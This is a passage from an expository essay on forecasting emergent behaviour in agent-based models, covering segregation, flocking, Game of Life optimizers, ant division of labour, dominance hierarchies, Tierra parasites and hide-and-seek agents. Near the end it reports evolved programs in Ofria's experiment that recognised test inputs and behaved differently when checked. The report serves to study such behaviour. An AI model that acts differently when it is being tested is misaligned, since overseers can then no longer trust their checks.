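| Grid | Newcomers replace unhappy residents | Different for the two types, in the cases solved so far | The less tolerant type takes over almost completely |

In an earlier model by the economist H. Peyton Young, residents on a ring have a very small probability of making moves that leave them worse off. In the long run, the ring splits into two uniform halves. But Immorlica and colleagues point out that this can take an exponentially long time, and that such models stay moderately segregated in the meantime. A theorem about the eventual state may therefore poorly predict segregation over any period that matters to a city.

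#### Which group ends up where

If both types have the same tolerance, the model treats them identically. Swapping the types throughout a random starting arrangement gives an equally likely arrangement, which develops in the same way with the types swapped. Without seeing the starting arrangement, we therefore can't predict which type of region a given cell will end up in with better than even odds, even with a theorem about the regions' sizes.

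A map of the starting positions helps with prediction. Immorlica and colleagues proved that if a sufficiently lopsided neighbourhood lies close to a resident and there are no unhappy residents of the opposite type for a long way around, that neighbourhood's majority type will probably take over the resident's cell. Near the borders between regions, the outcome can also depend on the random order in which residents move, so a forecaster with only the map could probably predict the middle of many regions but would be less sure of their edges.

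The theorems don't give actual sizes either, because of the unknown constant. They describe how the size grows as neighbourhoods get larger, but the size for w = 10 and τ = 0.45 still has to come from simulation.

### Flocks without a leader

Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, introduced what is now the standard simple model of flocking in 1995. Particles move at a constant speed on a square whose opposite edges are joined. At each step, every particle updates its direction:

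```
new direction  =  average direction of all particles within distance 1
                  +  a random angle between −η/2 and η/2
```

The average includes the particle itself. The parameter η sets the noise, from none at 0 to completely random directions at 2π.

Vicsek and colleagues measured how closely the particles' directions matched by adding their velocities as vectors and dividing the length of the sum by what it would be if all the particles moved the same way. The result is 1 when all the directions match and about 0.05 for 300 particles with random directions. With 300 particles in a square five units wide and η set to 0.1, all of them ended up moving in nearly the same direction.

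Common motion appears when the noise is below a critical value or the density is above a critical value. There was no formula for the critical noise, so Vicsek and colleagues used simulations to estimate it at 2.9 for a very large system with a density of 0.4 particles per unit area.

This transition occurs even though an existing theorem might have suggested it was impossible. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) explains that the Mermin-Wagner theorem rules out a common direction across a large two-dimensional system of this kind if the system is in equilibrium and its units influence only nearby ones. Vicsek's particles are not in equilibrium. They move and meet new neighbours, so a particle's direction can affect others that started far away.

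#### How the order disappears

Vicsek and colleagues simulated up to 10,000 particles and concluded that the agreement falls smoothly to zero as the noise approaches the threshold. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* reports the same for slow particles in systems of up to about 131,000. But *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) says that later work showed a sudden transition, like the one between a liquid and a gas. *Mechanism of the Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in Self-Propelled Particles with Alignment* (Yan, 2024) still describes the nature of the transition as a challenge.

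The difference matters for forecasts near the threshold. If the transition is smooth, a little more noise makes the flock slightly less orderly. If it is sudden, a flock and a disordered crowd can both persist at the same noise level, and which one we see depends on the system's history. The middle densities in the stadium experiment posed the same difficulty.

#### Why the direction stays open

The alignment rule does not refer to any compass direction. If we rotate all the starting positions and directions by 90 degrees and keep the same random angles, the whole history rotates with them. The rotated start is just as likely as the original, so a flock is equally likely to head north, east, south or west. This argument works for every angle on an unbounded plane, but on the square it works only for rotations and reflections that leave the square unchanged, so a flock could in principle favour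 directions parallel to the sides or diagonals.

This is a case of symmetry breaking, in which chance or small initial differences determine which of several outcomes equivalent under the rule occurs. Once the flock has formed, though, its direction is easy to forecast. With η = 0.1, each particle's random angle has a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians. If all 300 particles have roughly equal influence, these angles average out to turn the flock by only about 0.0017 radians per step. The turns partly cancel over time, so after 1,000 steps the flock has typically turned by about three degrees.

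### Measuring order automatically

Researchers had to choose each of the quantities above (flow, size of uniform regions, agreement in direction) for one particular model. Two studies from October 2025 tried measures that could apply to many models.

Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi (2025), in *Quantifying Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Models using Mean Information Gain*, measured how uncertain an observer remains about whether a cell is occupied after learning whether the cell next to it is. The score is measured in bits and ranges from 0 to 1. In their model, each agent picks another agent it can see and steps towards it. Changing what agents can see and whether they can share a cell produces four kinds of behaviour:

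| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| All agents gather and stop | 0.119 |
| Clusters move back and forth | 0.135 |
| Agents wander as a group | 0.928 |
| No visible pattern | 0.978 |

The score clearly separates the two orderly cases from the others. It doesn't reliably separate gathering from oscillating, because the oscillating runs have a standard deviation of 0.020, which is larger than the gap between the averages. Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi had to look at the agents' positions over time to tell the two apart. The score also doesn't measure direction, so it could fail to detect the change that matters most in Vicsek's model.

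Garrone (2025), in *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity*, looked for order over time in a model of caregivers and elderly people. An ε-machine is the smallest model that groups together all histories with the same forecast. If the past doesn't help with forecasting, there is only one group. Garrone found only one group when pooling the data from all pairs of caregivers and elders. Separate analyses of each pair found some dependence on the past, mainly in a variable for how walkable the surroundings were.

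These results depend on how the researcher turns the model's numbers into symbols. The calculation is automatic, but a person first has to decide which states count as the same. Garrone warns that a coarse coding can hide real patterns and a poor one can create patterns out of noise.

### From model thresholds to real populations

A threshold that is exact in a model can be wrong for the population the model represents. With 7.5-metre cells, the Rule 184 threshold of one half corresponds to 67 cars per kilometre. Raising the top speed to five cells per step, still without random braking, lowers it to 22. Tadaki and colleagues give a critical density of about 25 cars per kilometre for a Japanese expressway, compared with 80 to 90 on their track. They attribute the difference to speed, since expressway drivers travelled about three times as fast and needed about three times as much room. The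 track's critical density therefore roughly applies to the expressway once it is corrected for speed.

Differences in how people drive are harder to correct for. On the first day of the stadium experiment, the variation in speed that marks a jam did not grow with density, even with 40 cars on the track. Tadaki and colleagues thought the drivers had been extremely cautious, and left that day's main sessions out of their estimate. Excluding them is reasonable for studying normal driving, but the estimated threshold of 25 to 28 cars would have been a poor forecast for the first day, even though the track and the model of car were the same.

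It is unclear which version of the segregation model to use. Real residents differ in tolerance, some can't afford to move, and a city is neither a closed ring nor open to an endless supply of newcomers. The theorems show that such details can change the outcome from small clusters to vast uniform regions, or to the near-disappearance of one group.

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they produced it in any actual city. Immorlica and colleagues quote two researchers who say that most social scientists had previously blamed housing discrimination. A map of a segregated city is compatible with either explanation, so we can't infer from it how tolerant the residents are, and without knowing that, we can't use the theorems to make a forecast for the city.

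## Roles that will be filled by agents who cannot be named in advance

Schelling's model lets us forecast that a city will split into uniform neighbourhoods, but not which group will live on a given street. Similarly, we can often predict that some agent in a group will fill a role without knowing which one. We describe a role by what its holder does to or for the other agents, without identifying the holder. For example, "the ant that stings intruders" describes a role, and an ant with a blue paint mark holds it for as long as she stings intruders.

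### Source, signal and absorber

Building a computer in Life requires a source that keeps sending signals, a signal that carries information from place to place, and an absorber that removes unwanted signals. Each role can be defined without naming a particular pattern. In the logic gates described earlier, a glider gun, a glider and an eater fill the three roles, but other patterns can too. Buckingham's tracks used the Herschel as the signal, and Salo and Törmä's circuits used the position of stripes.

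People thought of some of these roles before they found anything to fill them, as with the glider and the glider gun. Describing a role makes the search easier because it gives a test for each candidate, but it doesn't guarantee that a candidate exists. Some rules related to Life have no spaceships, for instance, so under those rules no spaceship can serve as the signal.

### What would make a Life pattern an agent

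"Agent" can also be treated as a role, though it is harder to say what its holder has to do. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, by Krakovna and Kumar, starts from an essay by Alex Flint, who describes an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states, despite disturbances.

Life has no built-in boundary between an agent and its surroundings, since both consist of cells. Krakovna and Kumar therefore take a finite pattern p as the candidate agent and a whole board c as its surroundings. They place p on c, replacing whatever c had in those cells and in a margin one cell wide. Their first definition is then:

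```
p is robust for a target P within a set of surroundings C
    if, for every c in C, the board made by placing p on c
    sooner or later reaches a state in P
```

The larger C is and the smaller P is, the more p resembles an optimizer. An eater is a modest example. If the rest of the board holds only gliders on paths where the eater can absorb them, the board always ends up empty except for the eater. A block only continues to exist, and a glider knocked off course does not return to its old path. Krakovna and Kumar imagine a "mobile eater" that would move around looking for patterns to consume, which would be robust in many more surroundings.

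If p is robust for P within C, we can forecast that the board will reach P even when we lack the data to tell which member of C we are looking at.

Under the second definition, a pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal in the same surroundings C. Rotating a glider gun makes it fire into any of the four quarters of the board, provided the surroundings contain only still lifes that are out of the way. A computer built in Life can be retargeted by changing its input.

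The two properties may conflict. If changing a computer's input gives it a new goal, a stray glider that changes the input will also give it a new goal, so the computer is not robust for the old one.

Both definitions depend on what counts as a small target or a small change, which Krakovna and Kumar leave open. Rotating a gun is a small change if we measure the length of the instruction, but not if we count the cells that differ. They also had to withdraw the empty board as an example of an optimizing system, which they had included because it recovers from scattered cells that soon die. Every finite pattern can survive such cells in its empty areas, so every finite pattern would qualify by that standard.

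### Can a small region decide the future of a large one?

Flint's control question is how much a pattern could achieve in this way. On a Life board 10³⁰ cells wide and 10³⁰ cells high, a designer chooses the state of every cell in one corner square, 10²⁰ cells on a side, and all the other cells start in random states. The square covers one part in 10²⁰ of the board. Can the designer make the whole board look like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ ticks?

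No design can succeed for every random filling. For example, the rest of the board might be empty except for a copy of the designer's square in the opposite corner, rotated by 180 degrees. The board would then keep that symmetry forever, and a smiley face doesn't have it. Flint therefore asked only for success with at least 99% of the fillings. The final board also need only resemble the target, because an exact target might contain an orphan.

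Experts on Life agree that the random region will soon settle into ash, and they don't expect a rival machine there. The counting rule from the section on random starts supports this. Under that rule, a field of 10⁶⁰ cells should contain a given pattern at the start only if the pattern specifies no more than about 199 cells. A rival could still form later from debris, and the rule doesn't cover that case.

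The designer's main problem is therefore clearing the ash. One enthusiast fired gliders slowly into a field of ash along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more ash than it created and so cut a path. The result was a "stalagmite of ash", and someone who repeated the experiment with glider guns got the same result. In 2009, Dave Greene thought a reliable ash cleaner was very unlikely. After experiments in 2021, Greene wrote that the technology "isn't entirely proven yet" but looked much more likely to work than it had a year earlier.

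How reliable the cleaner has to be depends on the goal. Self-copying machines, as Greene noted in 2009, would only have to work slightly more often than they failed. Suppose each machine tries to build two copies before it stops working, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. It then leaves 2q copies on average, which is more than one if q is above one half. The descendants of a single machine still all die out with probability

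```
((1 − q) / q)²
```

which is 44% for q = 0.6. Starting with ten such machines would reduce the risk of losing them all to about 0.03%, if they don't interfere with one another. But multiplying is a much weaker goal than drawing a picture, which requires clearing nearly the whole board, including the debris of failed machines. The deadline also allows only one tick per cell. A single machine that cleared cells one at a time would be far too slow, so many would have to work at once.

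Flint proposed that any pattern able to do this would need perception, cognition and action that we would recognize as artificial intelligence. Some readers argued that a fixed routine might be enough once somebody had designed it, because ash is statistically the same everywhere and consists mostly of a few known objects. This seems a strong objection, since a designer who knows the rule and the common objects could do the thinking beforehand. Both sides could describe the role exactly, though neither had a pattern that could fill it.

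### One place and N identical agents

Suppose N agents follow the same rule and exactly one of them will become the leader. If nothing distinguishes the agents beforehand, each has a 1/N chance of becoming the leader.

If agents 1 and 2 swap starting states and all their random draws, the same history follows with the two agents exchanged, because the rule doesn't refer to the agents' numbers. If the original and swapped versions are equally likely, agents 1 and 2 are equally likely to lead. The same holds for every pair, and the N probabilities must add up to one, so each agent has a 1/N chance of leading.

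This argument can fail when agents hold different positions in the network. On a ring, a rotation can move any agent to any other agent's place without changing who is next to whom. But if one agent is connected to all the others, and they are connected only to it, no rearrangement that preserves the connections can move the central agent, and it may be much more likely to lead. If the role might stay vacant, the N probabilities add up to the chance that somebody fills it, rather than to 1.

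As with the direction of a flock, chance or an initial difference has to break the symmetry. Without either, two identical agents in identical situations will always do the same thing, so neither can become the leader.

Suppose the two agents each toss a coin in every round until one gets heads and the other tails, and the agent with heads becomes the leader. Each round has a 50% chance of producing a leader, so the chance of having one within ten rounds is 1,023 in 1,024, or about 99.9%. Before the first toss, however, any guess about which agent will lead has only an even chance of being right. The only information we lack to predict the leader is how the coins will land.

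### Two ants with different thresholds

Real agents usually do differ, and measuring the differences can show who is likely to take a role. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) modelled how ants divide up their work without a supervisor. Each task has a stimulus s, such as the hunger signals of larvae, which grows while nobody does the task. Each ant has a response threshold θ for the task and takes it up with probability

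```
s² / (s² + θ²)
```

An ant whose threshold equals the stimulus has an even chance of responding. Suppose ant A has a threshold of 10 and ant B a threshold of 30. If the stimulus is 10, A responds with probability 100/200 = 50% and B with probability 100/1,000 = 10%. If it is 30, the probabilities are 90% and 50%. If the two decide independently, the possible outcomes are:

| Stimulus | Only A works | Only B works | Both work | Neither works |
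|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| 30 | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |

At either level, when only one ant works, it is A nine times out of ten. The ratio of "only A" to "only B" is (30/10)² = 9 because the stimulus cancels out. The stimulus therefore determines how likely it is that somebody does the job, while the two thresholds determine which ant it will probably be if one works alone. If the thresholds were equal, each ant would be equally likely to be the one working alone.

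The role can also outlast its holder. If someone removes A, the task goes undone and the stimulus grows until B takes over. *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* describes the same process in a large colony, where workers with higher thresholds join in when the most responsive workers can't meet demand.

Pankiw and Page (2000), in *Response thresholds to sucrose predict foraging division of labor in honeybees*, measured how much sugar one-week-old bees needed to respond, then checked what the same bees were collecting two to three weeks later. The bees with the lowest thresholds became water foragers, followed in order of increasing threshold by pollen foragers, nectar foragers, bees that collected both pollen and nectar, and bees that returned empty. The thresholds therefore helped predict the bees' later roles, although a correlation across many bees doesn't make the prediction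 certain for any one of them.

### Identical workers that become specialists

Thresholds can also arise from the work itself. In Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg's *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, doing a task lowers a worker's threshold for it, and not doing it raises it. They simulated five identical workers and two equally demanding tasks, with only small random disturbances to make the workers differ. Workers 3, 4 and 5 became specialists in the first task, and workers 1 and 2 in the second.

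We can forecast the total amount of work from the model's equations without running a simulation. The stimulus for each task grows by 1 per unit of time and falls by 3/5 for each worker doing the task full time, so the two balance when each task has the equivalent of 5/3, or about 1.67, full-time workers. In the simulation, the three specialists in the first task spent about 55% of their time on it and the other two workers about 5%. The two specialists in the second task spent about 80% of their time on it and the other three about 5%. Both tasks therefore had the equivalent of about 1.75 full-time workers. But the equations are the same for all five workers and both tasks, so we can't use them to predict which worker will specialize in which task, or which task will get three specialists.

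Whether specialists appear depends on how fast workers forget. With 100 workers, slow forgetting made everyone a specialist in both tasks, fast forgetting produced no specialists, and intermediate rates divided the colony between the two tasks.

*Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested real workers that were almost as alike as the simulated ones. Clonal raider ants reproduce without mating, so colony members can be nearly genetically identical. Li and colleagues set up 36 colonies of four or eight ants, all 77 days old. Three times, they placed a dead ant of another species in each colony and recorded which ants tried to sting it.

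Some ants consistently attacked more readily than others. In the colonies of eight, the ants' ranks correlated at 0.28 between the first and second trials and at 0.46 between the second and third. In the colonies of four, the figures were 0.17, which could easily be chance, and 0.41. An ant's past behaviour was therefore a useful but weak guide to its future role. How much it had moved around before the trials did not help predict that role. More exploratory ants met the intruder more often, but were not detectably more likely to attack when they did.

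An ant's role can also depend on its companions. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, tracked ants of the same species in 120 colonies, some uniform and others an even mix of two genotypes, ages or body types. A model in which the two types differed only in their thresholds predicted that mixing them would make their behaviour differ more. This happened with body types, but the two genotypes became more alike when mixed, and mixing young and old ants made no clear difference. Ulrich and colleagues could explain all the results only by also letting workers differ in efficiency and larvae differ in how much work they demand. Measuring thresholds in one colony is therefore not always enough to predict which ants will do what in another.

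### Fish that met twice

Many small groups of animals form a linear dominance hierarchy, in which the top animal dominates all the others, the second dominates all but the first, and so on. In an experiment published in 2002, Ivan Chase and colleagues tested whether each animal's strength or temperament determines its rank by letting the same fish form a hierarchy twice.

*The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) describes an experiment in which cichlid fish met in pairs and one fish in each pair became dominant. The researchers separated the fish for two weeks, long enough for them to forget each other, and then reunited the pairs. In 94% of the pairs, the same fish dominated both times.

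They then did the same with groups of four. Only 75% of the relationships between two fish went the same way at both meetings, and only 27% of the groups formed the same hierarchy. If each of the six relationships in a group had been as stable as those of isolated pairs, and independent of the others, about 69% of the groups (0.94⁶) would have kept the same order. But 27% is still far more than the 4% we would expect if all 24 possible orders were equally likely, so the differences between the fish clearly mattered, though they were not enough to determine the ranks once other fish were present.

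Recent experience also predicted contest outcomes less well in groups. Among isolated pairs of another cichlid species, a fish that had just lost a contest lost the next one 87% of the time. In groups of four, it lost 59% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance.

The linear form is far more predictable than the ranks. If every relationship were settled by a fair coin, the probability of a linear order among n animals would be

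```
n! / 2^(n(n − 1)/2)
```

If the dominant animal in each pair were decided at random, the chance of a linear hierarchy would be 37.5% for four animals but only 0.015% for eight. Yet researchers often find linear hierarchies in groups of up to eight or ten. Chase and Lindquist explain this by how relationships among three animals change. If A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, a further attack soon reverses one of these relationships and makes the three linear. Linear threes become circular much less often. A simulation based on this rule closely matched hens forming hierarchies. Because it uses no information about the individual birds, it can forecast a mostly linear order but not which bird will be at the top.

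Even the linear order is unstable. In one group of four hens, the hierarchy switched between linear and non-linear five times on the first day. About half of the 14 groups of hens had a non-linear hierarchy at some point during 12 hours of observation.

In other species or settings, ranks are easier to forecast. *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish* reports that larger fish quickly took the higher ranks. In *Boldness Predicts Social Status in Zebrafish (Danio rerio)*, behaviour before two fish met indicated which would dominate. However, these fish were tested in isolated pairs, and Chase's cichlids were also predictable under that condition. Franz, McLean and colleagues (2015) found that individual traits and the effects of earlier wins and losses influenced baboons' ranks in *Self-organizing dominance hierarchies in a wild primate population*.

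### Eight markets with the same songs

A hit song is also a role, and record companies spend a lot of money trying to guess which song will fill it. We normally see each market's history only once, so it is hard to tell whether a hit was bound to succeed. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran copies of the same market side by side to produce several histories.

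The experiment, published in 2006, had 14,341 participants, who could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second, in a single list with the most downloaded at the top.

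In both versions, the songs' popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without download counts, with popular songs becoming more popular and unpopular songs less popular. The ranked list, which made other people's choices more prominent, increased the inequality further. So it was predictable that every world would have hits.

It was much harder to predict which songs would be the most popular. Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. The shares differed more than they did between random halves of the group that saw no download counts, and they differed most when the songs appeared in a ranked list. A song's popularity in the group that saw no counts, which the researchers used as a measure of quality, helped predict its success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other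 result was possible. The 48 songs therefore did not have equal chances of coming top.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants cannot remove this unpredictability. They are right about general facts, such as what a population likes, because the worlds had the same songs and statistically indistinguishable participants. Someone who knew the exact order in which people would arrive, and how each would react to any set of download counts, could calculate the winner, but no record company could ever collect such data.

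False information can also change who gets the role. In a later study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that less popular songs looked like favourites. Among 12,207 participants, this false popularity became real over time for most songs.

### Parasites among self-copying programs

In the cases so far, the researchers knew which role to look for. In Tierra, a simulated computer created by the ecologist Thomas Ray, new roles evolved among programs that could only copy themselves. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* describes a run that started with a single 80-instruction program in a memory of 60,000 instructions. Once its descendants had filled the memory with about 375 programs, the system began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Random bit flips altered some of the copies.

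No program could overwrite another's code, but any program could read and run it. To call its copying routine, a program searched nearby memory for a short sequence that marked the start of such a routine, instead of using a fixed address.

One flipped bit was enough to produce a parasite. Each program measured its length by finding the sequences that marked its beginning and end. Changing one bit in instruction 42 turned the marker for the copying routine into an end marker, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a 45-instruction offspring without a copying routine. The offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but it could find the missing routine in a neighbour, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and use that to copy itself.

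We can estimate how long such an error should take to appear. Copying flipped about one bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. A program has 80 instructions of five bits each, or 400 bits, so a particular bit should flip about once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies. Each copy takes about 813 steps of computation, so the wait should be roughly 4 to 10 million steps. Ray reports that parasites typically began to emerge within the first few million steps. The estimate is reasonably close, given that it leaves out other mutations that could shorten the wait.

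Someone who had thought of parasites could have forecast that they would appear and roughly when, but not which of the hundreds of programs would produce the first one.

Different programs could also fill the parasite's role. Some 79-instruction hosts evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite. Ray tested 15 parasites of a new size, 51 instructions, against one of these hosts, and only one parasite could persist.

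The parasite role could also disappear. Programs that Ray calls hyper-parasites let a parasite run their copying routine, but kept control of its processor and used it to copy themselves. This drove the parasites to extinction. The hyper-parasites then evolved into shorter programs that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because they passed control to one another. A 27-instruction cheater evolved that sat between two of these programs and intercepted control.

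### When a forecast about roles can fail

Predicting that someone will lead is trivial if the leader is just whoever ranks first. Any list of 48 songs has a most downloaded one unless there is a tie, even if everyone chooses at random. A useful forecast must specify beforehand what whoever fills the role will do, or how much the outcome will differ from chance. Salganik and colleagues hypothesized that visible download counts increase inequality. Their hypothesis would have failed if the eight worlds with visible counts had been no more unequal than the group without them.

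*Phenotypic variability between Social Dominance Ranks in laboratory mice* found a linear hierarchy in all the male groups but in only seven of the nine female groups. A forecast that every group of laboratory mice will form a linear hierarchy is therefore wrong, but a forecast that most groups will is consistent with these results. The second forecast would be more useful if it included a percentage and a deadline.

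A role also has to last longer than a single event. Some ant will be the first to sting an intruder, but if that ant were no more likely than any other to sting first in the next trial, the colony would have no defender role. Near-zero correlations between Li and colleagues' trials would have been evidence against a division of labour.

Removing the agent that holds a role tests whether the role exists apart from that agent. Theraulaz and colleagues simulated 100 workers and removed all 50 specialists in one task. The remaining workers began to take over if the specialists were gone for more than 1,700 units of time. If the absence lasted more than 3,700 units, the replacements tended to keep the job after the specialists returned. Fixed thresholds would not produce this second effect, so a real colony in which the replacements always gave up the job when the specialists returned would be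 evidence against learning.

To test the explanation above in Tierra, researchers could prevent programs from running one another's code. Ray's 45-instruction parasite should then be unable to reproduce, and if it spread anyway, the explanation would be wrong.

Forecasts that give every agent an equal chance can fail too. Chase's team observed 31 pairs of fish at two meetings each, and in 29 pairs the same fish dominated both times. If each fish had an even chance of dominating the second meeting regardless of the first, a result at least this consistent would occur about once in four million experiments.

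## Structures that nobody had named

Someone who knew about parasites from biology could have forecast that they would appear in Tierra. People fail to forecast some other structures because nobody has thought of them yet.

### The blinker watcher

Conway's group did not know about the glider until late 1969, when Richard Guy saw one leave the R-pentomino. Roberts writes in her biography of Conway, quoted on LifeWiki, that Conway had appointed Guy "blinker watcher". She describes Guy as precise and careful, unlike most of the others, and a less careful observer might have missed the glider.

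When the glider was discovered was partly luck, but anyone who kept watching random patterns would have seen one soon. The R-pentomino later releases five more gliders, and Johnston's census found an average of more than two gliders per random soup.

Conway chose the name because after two steps the glider is a shifted mirror image of itself, which mathematicians call a glide reflection. Once players had the idea of a moving pattern, they could look for others, and they had found three more by the end of 1970.

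### Chance, search and design

In *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*, Wolfram (2025) studied how people found the patterns that LifeWiki records. They usually began with a purpose, such as reflecting a glider, and either built something from known parts or had a computer test many candidates. Much more rarely, someone saw a pattern do something and then thought of a use for it.

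Players found the switch engine in 1971 while searching small patterns of connected cells for one that could reproduce itself. None could, but part of one pattern reappeared every 48 steps. It did so 24 times before breaking down, and the debris settled after 3,911 steps. Adding a block made the pattern travel forever and leave a regular trail. In 1991 someone made a spaceship by arranging thirteen switch engines so that they cleaned up their own debris, and people later did this with two.

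Search and design give very different results when the aim is a pattern that lasts as long as possible before dying out:

| Method | Size of starting pattern | Steps before it dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Random search through nearly 10¹⁶ patterns | 16 by 16 | 1,413 |
| Design, 2022 | 32 by 32 | 30,274 |
| Design, 2023 | 116 by 86 | At least 17↑↑↑3 |

The last number is a tower of powers of 17 whose height is a tower of seventeen 17s. The designed patterns had more room, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But nobody could ever run the third pattern to its end, so people had to prove that it dies out, while the search result could only come from running the pattern. Designers can often forecast what their patterns will do because they choose parts whose behaviour they already understand. In the simplest case, a block and a suitable spaceship n cells apart destroy each other after about 2n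 steps, so anyone can set the lifetime by choosing the distance.

Wolfram also counted the separate groups of cells in each pattern at each step, treating cells as one group if they were close enough to affect one another. Patterns that people had built tended to have many groups, while patterns found by searches often formed a single group that nobody could explain piece by piece. As people found smaller oscillators of a given period, these also tended to have fewer groups.

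Search has become the main source of new patterns, but someone must first think of a test for the search program to apply. Census programs did flag "objects with unusual growth", but Wolfram reports that players mostly ignored these because they saw no engineering use for them.

People can also know a pattern for years without recognizing what it does. In 1995 a search found a conduit, a pattern that moves a Herschel from one place to another, that takes 64 steps. Players then realized that a pattern known since 1972, which nobody had thought of as a conduit, had a similar effect in 28 steps.

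### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored +1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The agents learned by trial and error, and nothing rewarded them for touching a box or a ramp. Six strategies appeared in turn:

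| Strategy | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders lock boxes together as a shelter | After about 25 million games |
| Seekers climb in over a ramp | About 75 million games later |
| Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 10 million games later |
| Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box | After about 380 million games in all |
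| Hiders first lock all the boxes | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter. This works because an agent can move itself even when it isn't on the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it. Baker told Quanta Magazine, "We were not expecting that to happen", and OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that it did not know its environment supported some of the strategies.

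The researchers had written the movement rule themselves, so they could have worked out that box surfing was possible, just as Conway's group could have derived the glider. Their statistics would not have made it obvious, so somebody had to watch the games to notice it. Box surfing only slightly increased how far boxes moved during the main part of the game. The hiders' score kept falling even after they had learned the defence, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box.

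A strategy that was surprising the first time can be fairly predictable afterwards. Someone who repeated the original experiment today would have good reason to expect box surfing and could forecast roughly when it would appear. All six stages also appeared when each agent had its own neural network instead of a shared one, though this took more training. Fewer stages appeared when the arenas varied less.

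### Robots on their elbows and programs that played dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolving programs that surprised the people running them. In one, a team wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking, so that it could keep going if a leg broke. Their program sorted gaits by the percentage of time each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait for every combination of percentages. The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time, but the program found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

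The team's own grid had a place for this possibility, but they were wrong about whether anything could fill it.

In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent.

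In a 2025 experiment, Wolfram started with random 16-by-16 Life patterns and changed single cells at random, aiming for patterns that lasted longer before dying out. Most changes didn't help, but occasionally one lengthened the lifetime sharply. The resulting patterns had no separate parts and no mechanism that he could readily describe. One could reasonably have predicted that lifetimes would increase, but nobody could have described in advance how the longer-lived patterns would work.

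Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of the stories that researchers had sent in because they were surprising. The collection therefore shows that such surprises happen in many kinds of system, but not how often. They also warn about hindsight bias, because once somebody has explained a result, it looks easier to foresee than it was.

### Estimating how often something new will turn up

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often something new will turn up while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose we have examined n objects and sorted them into kinds. Then

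```
chance that the next object is of a new kind  ≈  N₁ / n
```

where N₁ is the number of kinds we have seen exactly once.

We can see why from the last object we examined. If the objects came in random order, each of the n was equally likely to be last. The last object was new when it arrived only if its kind appears nowhere else in the sample, which is true of N₁ of the n objects. The chance that the last object was new is therefore N₁/n, and the chance that the next one will be new is almost the same.

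Suppose we have identified 10,000 objects in the ash of random soups, and 40 kinds have appeared only once. The chance that the next object is of a new kind is then about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. We should expect about two new kinds among the next 500 objects, but we can't tell from this estimate what they will look like.

Without knowing N₁, we can still set an upper limit on the chance that the next object in the Catagolue census will be a new type. By June 2026 the census had recorded 553,848 types among 7.3 quadrillion objects. Even if every type had appeared only once, the estimated chance would be about one in 13 billion. Over the previous 15 months, the census found about one new type per 290 billion objects. The Good-Turing estimate would match that rate if about 4.5% of the types had appeared exactly once.

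#### When the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the objects are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. The twelve five-cell patterns in Gardner's column show how it can fail when that isn't true. Among the eleven that readers could settle by hand, every outcome occurs at least twice, so the estimated chance of a new outcome is zero, yet the twelfth pattern, the R-pentomino, has a new outcome. Eleven is a very small sample, however, and the patterns were taken from a list without repeats rather than drawn at random.

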